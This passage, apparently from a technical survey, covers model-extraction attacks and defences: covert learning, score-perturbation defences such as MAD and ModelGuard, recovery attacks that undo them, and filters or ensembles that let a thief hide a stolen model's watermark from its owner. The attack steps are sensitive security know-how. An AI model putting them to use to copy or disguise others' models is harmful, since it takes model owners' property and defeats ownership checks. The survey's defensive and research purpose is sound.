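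The algorithm for finding the parities has a flaw, at least in the version of the paper dated September 2021. To unmask an answer, it multiplies the answer by +1 if *s* overlaps a fresh random string in an even number of places, and by −1 if the number is odd. The proof relies on +1 being slightly more likely. But the algorithm never uses an all-zero *s*, and any other *s* has an even overlap with exactly half of all strings. The two signs are therefore equally likely, and multiplying by a random one destroys the information in the answer. The published bound on the number of queries, which grows at roughly the 5.8th power of the input length if every bit may matter, depends on the same step.

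The simpler construction for parities doesn't use this step, so the limit is better supported for parities than for decision trees. A repair may well exist. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025), which Karchmer co-wrote, still describes covert learning as a way to fool any polynomial-time detector of model theft.

The LPN assumption could also turn out to be false. The decision-tree theorem needs a strong form of it, in which solving the problem takes more than about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the hardness of LPN a foundational assumption in cryptography, but lists as an open question whether typical instances are as hard as the worst cases of some other problem. Cryptographers have shown this for an analogous problem, Learning With Errors, but that did not rule out unexpected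 attacks on the wider family of problems it belongs to. On November 30, 2026, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* described an attack on lattice-based encryption, which generally relies on Learning With Errors. The attack is not known to affect LPN.

For noisy parities, even breaking LPN wouldn't protect the owner from extraction. A detector that recognised the masked queries would solve the second version of LPN, which would give an efficient method for solving the first. A thief could use that method to learn the model from plain random queries, which a complete defence has to answer. Anand and colleagues similarly point out that covert learning is only of interest when learning from random examples is hard, because otherwise the learner can query at random.

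### How far the result reaches

The covert learner for decision trees sends queries that look like uniformly random bits. An image made of such bits looks like television static. The filter that Atli and colleagues trained to recognise the owner's kind of image could reject static without inconveniencing any customer, so the theorem doesn't rule out a sound defence of that type. Karchmer extends the attack to "concise" product distributions, in which each feature varies independently of the others, but only for functions that depend on few of the inputs (about the logarithm of the total). This extension doesn't cover photographs either, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. An attacker would need to hide queries inside realistic images, but the masking trick depends on adding strings together freely.

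A neural network can compute any small decision tree, so if the theorem holds, no efficient defence that serves random inputs can be sound for every network. We can conclude little from this about a particular image classifier, which may not resemble any small tree over its pixels. For functions that are not trees, Canetti and Karchmer guarantee that the copy's error is at most four times that of the best small tree, plus a small margin. But if the best tree is wrong on one input in eight, the guarantee allows an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

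Research on extraction without disguised queries is much further along. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives algorithms that reconstruct decision trees and random forests from queries with provably perfect fidelity. For neural networks, Schneier (2024), in *model extraction from neural networks*, reposted an abstract describing an attack that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer against an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters. Neither result covers hiding the queries, so they don't show that a thief could do the same while someone monitors the queries.

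Later work on covert learning has mostly moved away from the case of a single commercial service. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) spreads the queries over several servers and hides the function from any group that leaves out at least one of them. It does this for functions built from a small number of parities, and Anand and colleagues note that such a scheme needs no hardness assumption. An owner who examines each account separately is in much the same position as servers that don't share their records, so a thief with several accounts might be able to use a similar method without relying on LPN. Anand and colleagues study quantum data instead. They say that the original covert learning model has produced few new algorithms, and suggest that its strict requirements may be the reason.

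An owner can also use information that the theorem leaves out. Masking hides the content of the thief's queries but not their number. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the 1.4 billion queries in the parity example would cost $140,000, and a cap on each customer's usage would stop the attack well before that. The puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed also add work for customers who send many queries. A service can also check who its customers are, which doesn't depend on the distribution of their queries.

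Finally, the owner can change the answers. The theorem assumes that the service either answers truthfully or refuses, and the parity attack is very sensitive to wrong answers. With 10,000-bit strings, each unmasking combines about 100 recorded answers. If the service made a tenth of its answers wrong at random, their sum would be almost no better than a random guess. However, honest customers would get the same wrong answers, and a thief may have other ways to learn from the noisy answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* found that one defence of this type failed against ordinary learning algorithms, and suggested that preventing extraction may require giving up accuracy. *Model Privacy* (2025) develops a separate theory for the exchange of queries and answers, including when an owner needs a defence and which defences are optimal.

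## Does altering a model's answers help once the attacker knows how they are altered?

An owner who can't reliably tell attackers from customers can still make the model's answers less useful for training a copy. An image classifier normally returns a confidence score for every class, such as truck 0.70, car 0.20 and bus 0.10. Many customers act only on the top label. An attacker gains more from the full list, because the lower scores indicate which classes resemble each other. The owner can therefore keep the top label and distort the rest.

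Some customers use the scores, so the distortion has to stay within limits. It is usually measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, which is at most 2. For example, taking 0.5 from the top class and sharing it among the others gives a distortion of 1.

### Three ways to alter the scores

Reverse sigmoid, a defence from 2018, applies one fixed formula to every score. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, write it for a single clean score *y* as

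$$\hat y=\alpha\left[y-\beta\left(s\bigl(\gamma\,s^{-1}(y)\bigr)-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

where *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the sigmoid function, β and γ set the strength, and α rescales the scores so that they still add up to 1. With the settings used for CIFAR-10 (β = 0.21, γ = 0.2), a clean score of 0.90 becomes 0.88 before rescaling, which is hardly a change. But clean scores of 0.001 and 0.028 both become about 0.064, so that number alone no longer separates an impossible class from a faintly plausible one.

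Maximising angular deviation (MAD) targets the thief's training directly. Each answer the thief trains on shifts the copy's weights in some direction. MAD searches for an altered answer, within the permitted distortion, that shifts them in a direction as different as possible from the true one:

$$\max_{\hat y}\;\left\lVert\frac{G^{T}\hat y}{\lVert G^{T}\hat y\rVert}-\frac{G^{T}y}{\lVert G^{T}y\rVert}\right\rVert^{2}$$

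*G* contains the derivatives of a network's log scores with respect to its weights. The owner doesn't have the thief's network, so they use a randomly initialised one instead.

Adaptive misinformation alters only the answers to queries that a distinguisher flags, in this case an out-of-distribution detector. It mixes the clean answer with the output of a second network, *m*, which the owner has trained to give the correct class a low score:

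$$\hat y=(1-a)\,y+a\,m(x),\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\nu\,(y_{\max}-\tau)\bigr)}$$

With ν = 1,000, this method works as a switch. The client gets the clean answer if the model's top score is above the threshold τ, and misinformation otherwise. Customers with unusual images also get misinformation. Unlike the other two methods, this one can change the top label.

Tang and colleagues tested all three defences on a Caltech256 classifier that was 85.67% accurate. The attacker queried it with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a copy with the same architecture. Without a defence, the copy reached 83.00% accuracy. Reverse sigmoid lowered this to 76.92%, adaptive misinformation to 76.22% and MAD to 66.20%. However, an attacker who discarded the scores and trained only on the top labels reached 72.47% against MAD, which was better than training on the altered scores.

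### Undoing the alteration

A more ambitious attacker restores the original scores. D-DAE, an attack from 2023, first uses a classifier to infer which defence is running, then uses a generative model to reverse the defence's changes.

1. The thief trains some small "shadow" models on public data and records their clean scores.
2. The thief applies each known defence to those scores, which produces as many before-and-after pairs as needed.
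3. From these pairs, a classifier learns to recognise each defence by its output.
4. For each defence, a generative network learns to turn altered scores back into clean ones.
5. The thief queries the owner's service, identifies the defence, restores the scores and trains the copy on them.

This thief needs a list of candidate defences and the ability to run them, but not the owner's training data or clean scores. Tang and colleagues told their attacker which defence was in use, so the attack didn't need the classifier, and trained the generative network on a million pairs from 20 shadow models. The accuracy of the copy of the MAD-protected model recovered from 66.20% to 80.16%. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two stages. This attack improved the accuracy of copies by up to 82.42% against four defences, and had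 promising results against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to encoders, which turn an image into a long list of numbers called a feature vector. Customers feed these vectors into their own classifiers. The vectors are longer and more irregular than confidence scores, and owners can protect them by setting all but the largest entries to zero, by rounding, or by adding random noise. Ren and colleagues trained 128 shadow encoders, plus one detector and one generator for each defence. For each answer, the attack uses the generator whose detector is most confident, so it can adapt when an owner switches defences between queries.

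The largest gain was on handwritten digits, where the owner combined rounding with noise. The surrogate's accuracy rose from 71.24% to 95.87%. On CIFAR-10, with the same combination and the same underlying attack, it rose only from 61.11% to 70.10%. Training the generators took about 4 to 9 hours, depending on the dataset, and the thief can reuse them against other encoders.

Ren and colleagues also tested the attack against defences it had not trained on. When the attacker had prepared for rounding and noise but the owner zeroed the small entries, recovery raised accuracy on digits from 57.43% to 64.47%. The same attack without recovery scored 79.65% against zeroing in the main experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Recovery still helped against an unfamiliar defence, but by less than against defences the attack had trained on.

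Attackers can use much cruder recovery methods against language models because the answers are text. The adaptive attackers in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* paraphrase the protected answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. They need no clean examples, keys or feedback from a detector, but rewriting the answers may also remove information that would have made the copied model more faithful to the original.

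### How good can recovery get?

Tang and colleagues asked how well any recovery method could do. Let *Y* be the clean answers to a thief's queries. The owner returns *Ŷ* = *p*(*Y*), where *p* is the perturbation. The thief trains on *Ỹ* = *r*(*Ŷ*), where *r* is the recovery function. A naive thief uses the altered answers as they are, so *r* changes nothing. In D-DAE, *r* is the generative network.

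Their attacker knows the perturbation well enough to reproduce it on any clean answer. The attacker also knows the architecture of the owner's model, has images from a similar domain, and can send unlimited queries. If errors count by their square, the best possible recovery function is the Bayes estimator:

$$r^{*}(\hat Y)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\mid\hat Y\,]$$

This is the average of all the clean answers that could have produced the altered one, weighted by how likely each is. In principle, the thief can compute it by brute force, listing every possible clean answer, applying *p* to each, and averaging the clean answers whose altered versions match what the service returned.

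There are far too many possible answers for a complete table, so Tang and colleagues built a partial one. They drew 20 random candidates around each of the 50,000 true clean answers, giving a million entries. With this table, the copy of the MAD-protected model reached 82.80%, almost the same as with no defence.

A real attacker couldn't build that table, because the defence hides the true clean answers. Tang and colleagues reply that their attacker doesn't know which clean answer belongs to which image, and that they kept the candidates from clustering too tightly. But the altered version stored with each entry lets the attacker match many of the clean answers to their images. The candidates in this test were also very close to the true answers. With 256 classes, those around a clean score of 0.9 typically varied by only about 0.007.

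The 82.80% is a worst case because the attacker also had the auxiliary networks that MAD and adaptive misinformation use, which a careful owner would keep secret, like a key. D-DAE's 80.16% is a better guide to what a thief could achieve because it relied on shadow models instead of the owner's clean answers, although that thief could also run the exact perturbation. Both attacks removed most of MAD's protection.

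### A floor under the recovery error

The owner's best response is to make many different clean answers produce the same altered one. Tang and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the conditional entropy *h*(*Y* | *Ŷ*), which is larger when the clean answers are more spread out given the altered ones. For *N* queries and *C* classes, they prove that every recovery function has an expected error of at least

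$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde Y-Y\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\right)$$

Suppose the answer is a single score, and the thief can infer from the altered version only that the clean score lies in an interval of width *w*, with every value equally likely. The entropy is then ln *w*, and the bound is *w*<sup>2</sup>/17.1. The thief's best guess is the midpoint, which has an average squared error of *w*<sup>2</sup>/12, about 1.4 times the bound. Doubling the width quadruples both the bound and the error.

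The formula can be applied to confidence scores by leaving out the last one. The scores add up to 1, so the others determine the last score, and including it would make the entropy of the list minus infinity and the bound zero.

A more serious limitation is that the bound accounts only for what the thief can infer from the altered answers, but the thief also has the images. If a photograph plainly shows a truck, that narrows down the clean scores, so the true uncertainty is lower than *h*(*Y* | *Ŷ*) and the guaranteed error is smaller. The bound is also on the error in recovering the scores, and a thief can make a good copy without recovering them exactly.

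### Giving many answers the same scores

One of *ModelGuard*'s two versions, ModelGuard-W, is designed for a thief who barely tries to recover the original scores. It moves as much of the score as it can to the classes the model rated least likely. With a permitted distortion of 1, it would turn (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) into roughly (0.5, 0, 0.5), keeping the first class just ahead. This was the strongest defence against a naive thief, whose copy reached only 56.02%, but the partial Bayes attack raised that back to 80.83%.

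ModelGuard-S uses quantisation, which replaces many nearby values with one representative, called a centroid. It keeps an ordered list of centroids for each top label, so it never changes that label.

1. The model computes the clean scores for a new query.
2. If no centroid on the list for that label is within the permitted distortion, ε, the clean scores become a new centroid at the end of the list.
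3. The service returns the first centroid on the list that is within ε, even if a later one is closer.

Take three classes and ε = 0.4, with the first class on top each time.

| Query | Clean scores | Distance from first centroid | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Image B | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.30 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Image C | (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) | 0.30 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
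| Image D | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | 0.50 | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) |
| Image B again | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.30 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |

The thief gets the same scores for images B and C. Even a thief who knew both clean lists, but not which belonged to which image, could do no better than average them. The average is (0.675, 0.175, 0.15), which is wrong by 0.125 on the top score for each image.

The last row shows why the order matters. By the time the thief asks about B again, D has created a second centroid, and B is closer to that one (0.20) than to the first (0.30). A service that always returned the nearest centroid would now give a different answer, and the thief could infer that B lies near the boundary between the two groups. When Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 queries twice to a nearest-centroid version of the Caltech256 service, 2,335 answers changed. Averaging the two answers cut the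 recovery error on those queries from 0.300 to 0.193. Too few answers changed to affect the copy's accuracy much, but the ordered list removes the leak.

Some information still gets out because the first answer in each group, such as the one for image A, is unaltered. The error bound can only apply to later answers. An owner should also use one list for all clients. If each account had its own list, a thief could send the same images from two accounts in a different order and compare the answers.

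The table gives the accuracy of the Caltech256 copies in the tests by Tang and colleagues. The last column includes attacks that the other columns leave out.

| Defence | Trained on answers as given | Trained on top labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 72.47% | 83.00% | 83.00% | 83.00% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 72.47% | 80.76% | 82.81% | 82.81% |
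| MAD | 66.20% | 72.47% | 80.16% | 82.80% | 82.80% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22% | 67.20% | 77.38% | 82.78% | 82.78% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 72.47% | 50.97% | 80.83% | 80.83% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 72.47% | 74.28% | 75.17% | 75.17% |
| Service returns only labels | 72.47% | 72.47% | 73.23% | 68.31% | 75.81% |

ModelGuard-S was the only altered-score defence to hold up. Even with unrealistic help, the partial Bayes attack reached only 75.17%. This doesn't show that the defence would withstand every attack, because Tang and colleagues lacked the computing power for a complete table and acknowledge that a partial one can bias the estimate.

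Rounding is also a form of quantisation, but a weak one. Keeping one decimal place still leaves many possible answers, and the best attack reached 81.76%. Rounding also fails against cryptanalytic extraction, in which the attacker solves for a network's weights from tiny differences between outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how rounding hides those differences but an adaptive attacker gets around it by measuring the slope over longer intervals.

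No published attack appears to have broken ModelGuard-S since 2024, though this may only be because few people have tried. *QUEEN*, which proposes a later defence, compares it with ModelGuard-W.

### Random noise and repeated queries

Random noise is not necessarily harder to undo than a fixed rule, because an attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. If the noise averages zero, 100 repeats reduce it to a tenth of its original size. If it doesn't, the attacker is left with a fixed distortion of the clean scores, which they can try to reverse with a lookup table or a generative network. For this reason, Tang and colleagues leave random perturbations out of their analysis.

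Repeating queries can be expensive, however. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) tested this on graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as research papers linked by shared authors. Its defence adds more noise as a client's queries cover more of the network. Repeating each query up to 200 times barely helped the attacker. Repeating it 1,000 times helped, but even with 2,000 repeats the copy was about 14% less accurate than a copy of an undefended model. At 2,000 repeats per query, an attacker who wanted 50,000 answers would have to pay for 100 million.

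Xu and colleagues suggest giving the same query the same noise every time, so that averaging repeated answers doesn't remove it. The attacker can instead send slightly different versions of each image. In one attack that Tang and colleagues tested, the attacker averaged the answers for three cropped or flipped versions of every photograph. This was the best attack on the service that returned only labels, raising the copied model's score from 72.47% to 75.81%, presumably because three labels together give a rough measure of confidence.

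### What the top label gives away

A defence that alters a model's scores but preserves the top label can't protect the model better than returning only the label, because an attacker can discard the scores and train on the labels. How much the owner can gain therefore depends on how much the scores would help an attacker who already has the labels, which varies a great deal between tasks.

| Dataset | Classes | Owner's model | Best copy, no defence | Best copy, labels only | Best copy, ModelGuard-S |
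|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 200 | 82.19% | 71.28% | 53.33% | 55.56% |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 85.67% | 83.00% | 75.81% | 75.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 61.19% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 86.16% | 85.36% |

Returning only labels, without scores, lowers the stolen model's accuracy by 18 percentage points on bird species, where many classes look alike, but by less than 2 on CIFAR-10. ModelGuard-S gives about the same protection while still giving customers usable scores. Customers can use these to recognise unfamiliar images, on which the top score tends to be lower. With a distortion of up to 0.75, a familiar image still scored higher than an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time, whereas labels alone are no better than chance at telling them apart.

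The attacker in these tests used general photographs from ImageNet or a smaller version of it. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) shows that an attacker with better data can copy a model closely from its labels alone. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 97.14% accuracy that returned only its top label. With 45,000 queries from the original training collection, the copy agreed with the target on 96.84% of test images. Agreement was 91.76% with photographs from a different collection covering the same ten classes, and 74.00% with pictures from an image generator.

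Oliynyk and colleagues also found that the most accurate copy agreed with 98.18% of the target's correct answers but only 51.40% of its mistakes. This helps explain why labels are enough for an attacker who wants accuracy. The copy mostly learns the right answers, which an honest service has to give its customers anyway. Still, in every study in their review that compared labels with full scores, the scores produced better copies.

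Altered scores protect better against an attacker who has few real images. When Tang and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 photographs and generated the other queries from them, the copy of the undefended Caltech256 model reached 63.16%. MAD cut this to 8.48%, and the partial Bayes attack raised it only to 36.26%. Training on labels alone gave 29.86%.

### Giving up some correct labels

Newer defences alter more than the lower scores, at some cost to the service's own accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, try to make the copy learn in reverse. The owner trains shadow models to imitate a partly trained copy. If *y* is the true answer and *y*′ the shadow models' average answer, training would normally move the copy from *y*′ towards *y*. QUEEN returns

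$$\tilde y=2y'-y$$

which lies equally far from *y*′ in the opposite direction. Suppose the shadow models give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the truth is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The copy should raise the first score by 0.1, but QUEEN returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which teaches it to lower that score by 0.1. If the true answer is more confident, the reversed one can put the wrong class on top or contain negative numbers, in which case QUEEN returns the closest valid list.

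The defence begins reversing answers for a class once the client's queries have covered a set share of that class's typical images. For atypical images, it instead pushes the scores towards the edge of another class.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained directly on QUEEN's altered answers got a copy with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. An attacker who kept only the labels got 81.17%, and the partial Bayes attack reached 84.24%, compared with 87.42% with no defence. QUEEN therefore lowered the best copy's accuracy by about 3.2 points, while the service's own accuracy fell by 2.7 points, from 92.74% to 90.01%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is limited once an attack can restore the correct top label, but add that these attacks require many shadow models, which take a lot of computation to train.

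ADAGE goes further and returns wrong labels on purpose. Networks usually contain communities, meaning groups whose members have more links with one another than with outsiders. If a client's queries have covered a fraction τ of the communities, ADAGE swaps the top score with that of a randomly chosen class with probability

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{10(1-2\tau)}}$$

This figure is below 1% for a client who has covered a quarter of the communities, 50% at half and over 99% at three quarters. On a network of research papers, the defence cut the accuracy of the best-known attack's copy from 88.53% to 36.90%, close to random guessing among the three classes. Customers who stayed within one community still got 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with 90.04% for the undefended model.

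Majority voting is of little use against this defence. With three classes and ρ = 0.99, the service returns the correct label 34% of the time and each wrong one 33%, so the thief would need to repeat each query a very large number of times to identify the correct label. A thief who knows the communities can instead keep most queries within one of them. In a related test, where the service returned feature vectors, that thief's copy reached 55.17%, compared with 87.26% without the defence.

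ADAGE assumes that customers have narrower interests than thieves, so a legitimate customer who needs answers from across the network gets wrong labels too. It also tracks coverage separately for each account, so a thief might evade it by using several accounts. For services that return scores or labels, Xu and colleagues suggest requiring more work for queries that reveal more about the model, as Dziedzic and colleagues did with their puzzles.

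## Can a thief recognise the owner's watermark or test queries?

Altered answers don't stop a thief who is satisfied with the top labels, so an owner may have to identify the copy afterwards with verification queries. Now the thief, rather than the owner, looks for suspicious inputs. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes a thief who sees every query and answer and may block or change them. A thief who can recognise the verification queries doesn't need to remove the watermark from the model, because they can keep the owner from seeing it.

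### A filter in front of the stolen model

Hitaj and Mancini described two attacks of this kind in *Have You Stolen My Model?*. Both target the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues, and neither changes the stolen model. For the detector attack, the thief must know that the triggers are abstract images, but need not know which ones. The thief must also have a small set of photographs similar to the model's training data.

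1. The thief gathers ordinary photographs and an equal number of abstract images, some from a script and some from the web.
2. The stolen model, minus its last layer, turns each image into a list of features.
3. The thief trains a small network on these features to separate the two groups. Each pass through the data took under two seconds on a laptop.
4. The service runs this detector on every incoming query. If the detector fires, the service returns a random class, because a refusal might look suspicious. Otherwise it returns the stolen model's answer.

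The detectors were 93% to 96% accurate with five well-known image networks as the stolen model. Hitaj and Mancini don't say how the errors were split between the owner's test queries and customers' photographs. If the error rate was the same for both, 4% to 7% of customers' photographs would also get random answers.

Take the earlier example of a judge with 20 triggers, ten classes and a threshold of 12 matches. Suppose the detector catches 90% of triggers. The other 10% get the secret label, and a caught trigger still gets it by luck one time in ten, so each trigger matches with probability

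$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19$$

About 4 of the 20 match. The chance of reaching 12 is about 6 in 100,000, so the test fails.

An owner could send more triggers, since a large enough sample will distinguish an innocent model, which matches only 10% of them, from the guarded copy, which matches 19%. With the 2,000 queries that *DeepTracer* uses, the guarded copy would match about 380 times, just short of that method's threshold of 400. A threshold of 300 would catch nearly every such copy, and an innocent model would reach it less than once in 10 billion trials. But this false-positive rate depends heavily on the 10% figure. An innocent model that matched 13% of triggers would reach 300 about 5 times in 1,000. Verification can also take many more queries. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calculates that a watermark which works on only 10% of queries takes 7,730 of them to verify, if the owner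 accepts a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance of missing a copy.

*Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022) describes a version of the attack in which the thief's service answers a suspected trigger with any label except the model's own, so caught triggers never match. In the example, the copy would match only on the 10% of triggers that the detector misses. This is the same rate as an innocent model, so no number of queries would distinguish the two. A better detector would push the rate below 10%, which might look odd, but the thief could correct that by returning the model's own label for a few of the suspected triggers.

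In the ensemble attack, a thief steals several models that do the same job from different owners and returns the majority answer, or one of the answers at random if there is no majority. Only one of the models was trained to give the secret label for a given owner's trigger, so the others usually outvote it. Hitaj and Mancini tried this with digit classifiers that each carried ten triggers. On average, an owner could verify at most 25.5% of their triggers when the thief used seven models, and 34% when the thief used three. At 34%, a copy would reach 12 matches out of 20 only about 1.5% of the time. The thief doesn't need training data or to know the triggers, and customers may even get better answers, but stealing and running three models takes more resources than one.

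### What the thief needs to build the filter

Li and colleagues sort the possible filters by what the thief knows about the triggers.

| What the thief knows | Filter the thief can build |
|---|---|
| The recipe for making triggers, and the owner's key | A list of the exact triggers |
| The recipe, which leaves an obvious trace | A simple rule, such as flagging pixel values outside the normal range |
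| The recipe, which leaves no obvious trace | A classifier trained on home-made triggers and ordinary queries |
| Some exposed triggers, but not the recipe | A classifier trained on those triggers and ordinary queries |
| Neither the recipe nor any triggers | None |

An owner can't count on keeping the watermarking method secret. Li and colleagues argue that everyone has to know the method, because otherwise anyone could present an arbitrary set of odd inputs as a watermark and claim somebody else's model. Using the key in a dispute also exposes the key.

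The last row of the table is too optimistic for the owner, because a thief can look for anything that doesn't resemble ordinary traffic. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) tests such a thief on a watermark for federated learning, in which many people's devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Every participant receives the model, so any of them can steal it. The owner has no training data to make triggers from, so it uses images of random noise with a distinctive pattern for each class.

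The thief in this test trained a detector on their own share of the data and a public collection of unrelated photographs. The 100 participants had an average of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and some could pool their data. Tekgul and colleagues looked for the setting with the fewest false alarms.

| Participants pooling data | Triggers caught, representative data | Triggers caught, uneven data | Ordinary inputs flagged, representative data | Ordinary inputs flagged, uneven data |
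|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 89.5% | 0.8% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 90.8% | 2.5% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 91.8% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

With representative data, even a lone thief would usually escape. The judge in this scheme requires 47 matches out of 100 triggers, but if the detector catches 64 of the triggers and the service answers those at random, only about 42 will match. But when each participant's data covered the classes unevenly, as is common in practice, a lone thief would have given useless answers to more than half of ordinary queries. Tekgul and colleagues conclude that this kind of evasion is not a concern for real federated learning.

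That conclusion is more reliable for a thief who has just stolen the model than for one who has been running a service for a while. A thief who runs a service steadily receives ordinary inputs from paying customers, and Li and colleagues' attacker collects training examples for the filter this way. The owner could test the service before it has many customers, but would have to find it first.

### Unusual to other models, ordinary to the thief

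A trigger has to be unusual in some respect, or innocent models would answer it the same way as the copy. Abstract images are unusual enough, but a thief's detector finds them easily. The owner could try to avoid detection by making the images look more like ordinary inputs, but then something else about them has to make the marked model answer differently from innocent ones.

*How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a "blind watermark" that uses three networks. An encoder takes an ordinary photograph and the owner's logo and produces a photograph nearly identical to the original. A discriminator tries to tell the encoder's output from real photographs, and the encoder learns to fool it. Meanwhile, the third network, the owner's model, learns to give the altered photograph a randomly chosen label and the original its correct one. Smaller alterations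 are harder for a thief to detect but also harder for the model to learn.

The marked models returned the secret label for more than 90% of the triggers, compared with 9% to 13% for unmarked models. Li, Hu and colleagues then gave a thief 10% of the training data and the published recipe, so the thief could make triggers and train a detector on them. They scored the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary image, so guessing scores 0.5. A simple detector scored 0.5 on the blind watermark and over 0.94 on older triggers. A detector that used features from ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 0.65 on the blind watermark and 0.98 on the older triggers.

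A detector that scores 0.65 isn't much use to a thief. If its suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a thief willing to give bad answers to 10% of customers would catch only about 23% of triggers. Nearly 80% would still match, and the copy would fall short of 12 matches out of 20 in only about one test in a hundred. But the detectors in these experiments were small, so 0.65 doesn't set a limit on what a thief could achieve. The stolen model gives different answers to a trigger and its original, so it must contain information that separates them, and a thief who holds the file may find a better way to use that information.

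Li, Wang and Zhu use unmodified images from the owner's training data as triggers, so only the labels are unusual.

1. The owner picks the images and computes a short code for each one with a hash function.
2. The secret key and the codes together determine each image's label. Each label also depends on the images before it, so the order matters.
3. The owner trains the model on these labels and publishes a single digest that commits to the whole set.
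4. In a dispute, the judge sends the images to the suspect service in a shuffled order. The owner reveals the true order only after the judge has recorded the answers.

An innocent model gives each trigger photograph its correct label, which matches the label assigned by the owner's key about one time in ten. Before a dispute, a thief's filter cannot tell the triggers from customers' images, because both come from the same distribution. The dispute exposes the triggers, and the thief can then block them. The watermarked model also has to learn wrong labels for ordinary photographs.

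Neither scheme withstands the ensemble attack, which may work even better against ordinary-looking triggers. Independent models give scattered answers to an abstract image, so the secret label can win a tie. But they mostly agree on an ordinary photograph of a truck, so two models answering "truck" would outvote one that gives the secret label. Ordinary-looking triggers therefore protect the owner from a thief who uses a detector, but probably not from one who combines three models.

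### Hard questions with correct answers

Secret wrong answers can also harm the owner's model. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how easily an attacker could alter images to make watermarked models misclassify them. The "evasion" in the paper's subtitle refers to these altered images, called adversarial examples, not to a thief avoiding verification.

Zhu and colleagues tested four earlier watermarks on Imagenette, a small collection of high-resolution photographs in ten classes. One attack looked for a single change to at most 200 pixels, under 0.5% of the image, that would fool the model on as many images as possible. It succeeded on 2.4% of images for an unmarked model, 12.3% for the least affected watermark, and 67% to 83% for the other three. A second attack changed up to 50 pixels, chosen separately for each image. It succeeded on 32.4% of images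 for an unmarked model, 38.9% for the least affected watermark, and 72% to 85% for the rest. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the wrong answers that watermarked models memorise, which leave shortcuts that an attacker can find without knowing the triggers.

Their alternative uses queries that the marked model gets right and other models get wrong. An image generator produces pictures that clearly belong to a class but that an ordinary classifier gets wrong, and the owner trains the model to recognise them. With this watermark, the two attacks had success rates of 2.5% and 21.2%, so the model was as safe as an unmarked one against the first attack and safer against the second.

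A very accurate model that wasn't stolen might also classify the hard trigger pictures correctly. To allow for this, the owner keeps a second group of generated pictures that the marked model misclassifies, and subtracts the suspect model's accuracy on this group from its accuracy on the triggers. A model that is good at hard pictures in general should do well on both groups. For unmarked models, the difference was between −1% and 0.2% on three datasets.

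Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a thief could filter out the triggers. The thief had 10% of the training data, did not know the recipe, and flagged images whose features were unusual for their class. The table shows the watermark accuracy that remained after filtering, which was at least 99% beforehand in every case. For the hard pictures, watermark accuracy means the difference between the two groups.

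| Type of trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pattern (EWE) | 78.8% | 17.4% | 61.4% |
| Added pattern (RS) | 73.8% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Mislabelled images (MBW) | 75.2% | 62.8% | 36.0% |
| Blends of two classes (MEA) | 34.2% | 37.8% | 1.2% |
| Hard generated pictures | 91.8% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The hard pictures passed the filter best, and using the filter lowered the accuracy of the model with this watermark by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and 8 on CIFAR-100. A thief who knew how the pictures were made would be harder to stop, because they could run an image generator and train a detector on its output, much as Hitaj and Mancini did with abstract images. Ensembles also remain a threat, since the owner chooses these pictures because other models get them wrong.

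### Test queries that blend in with customers'

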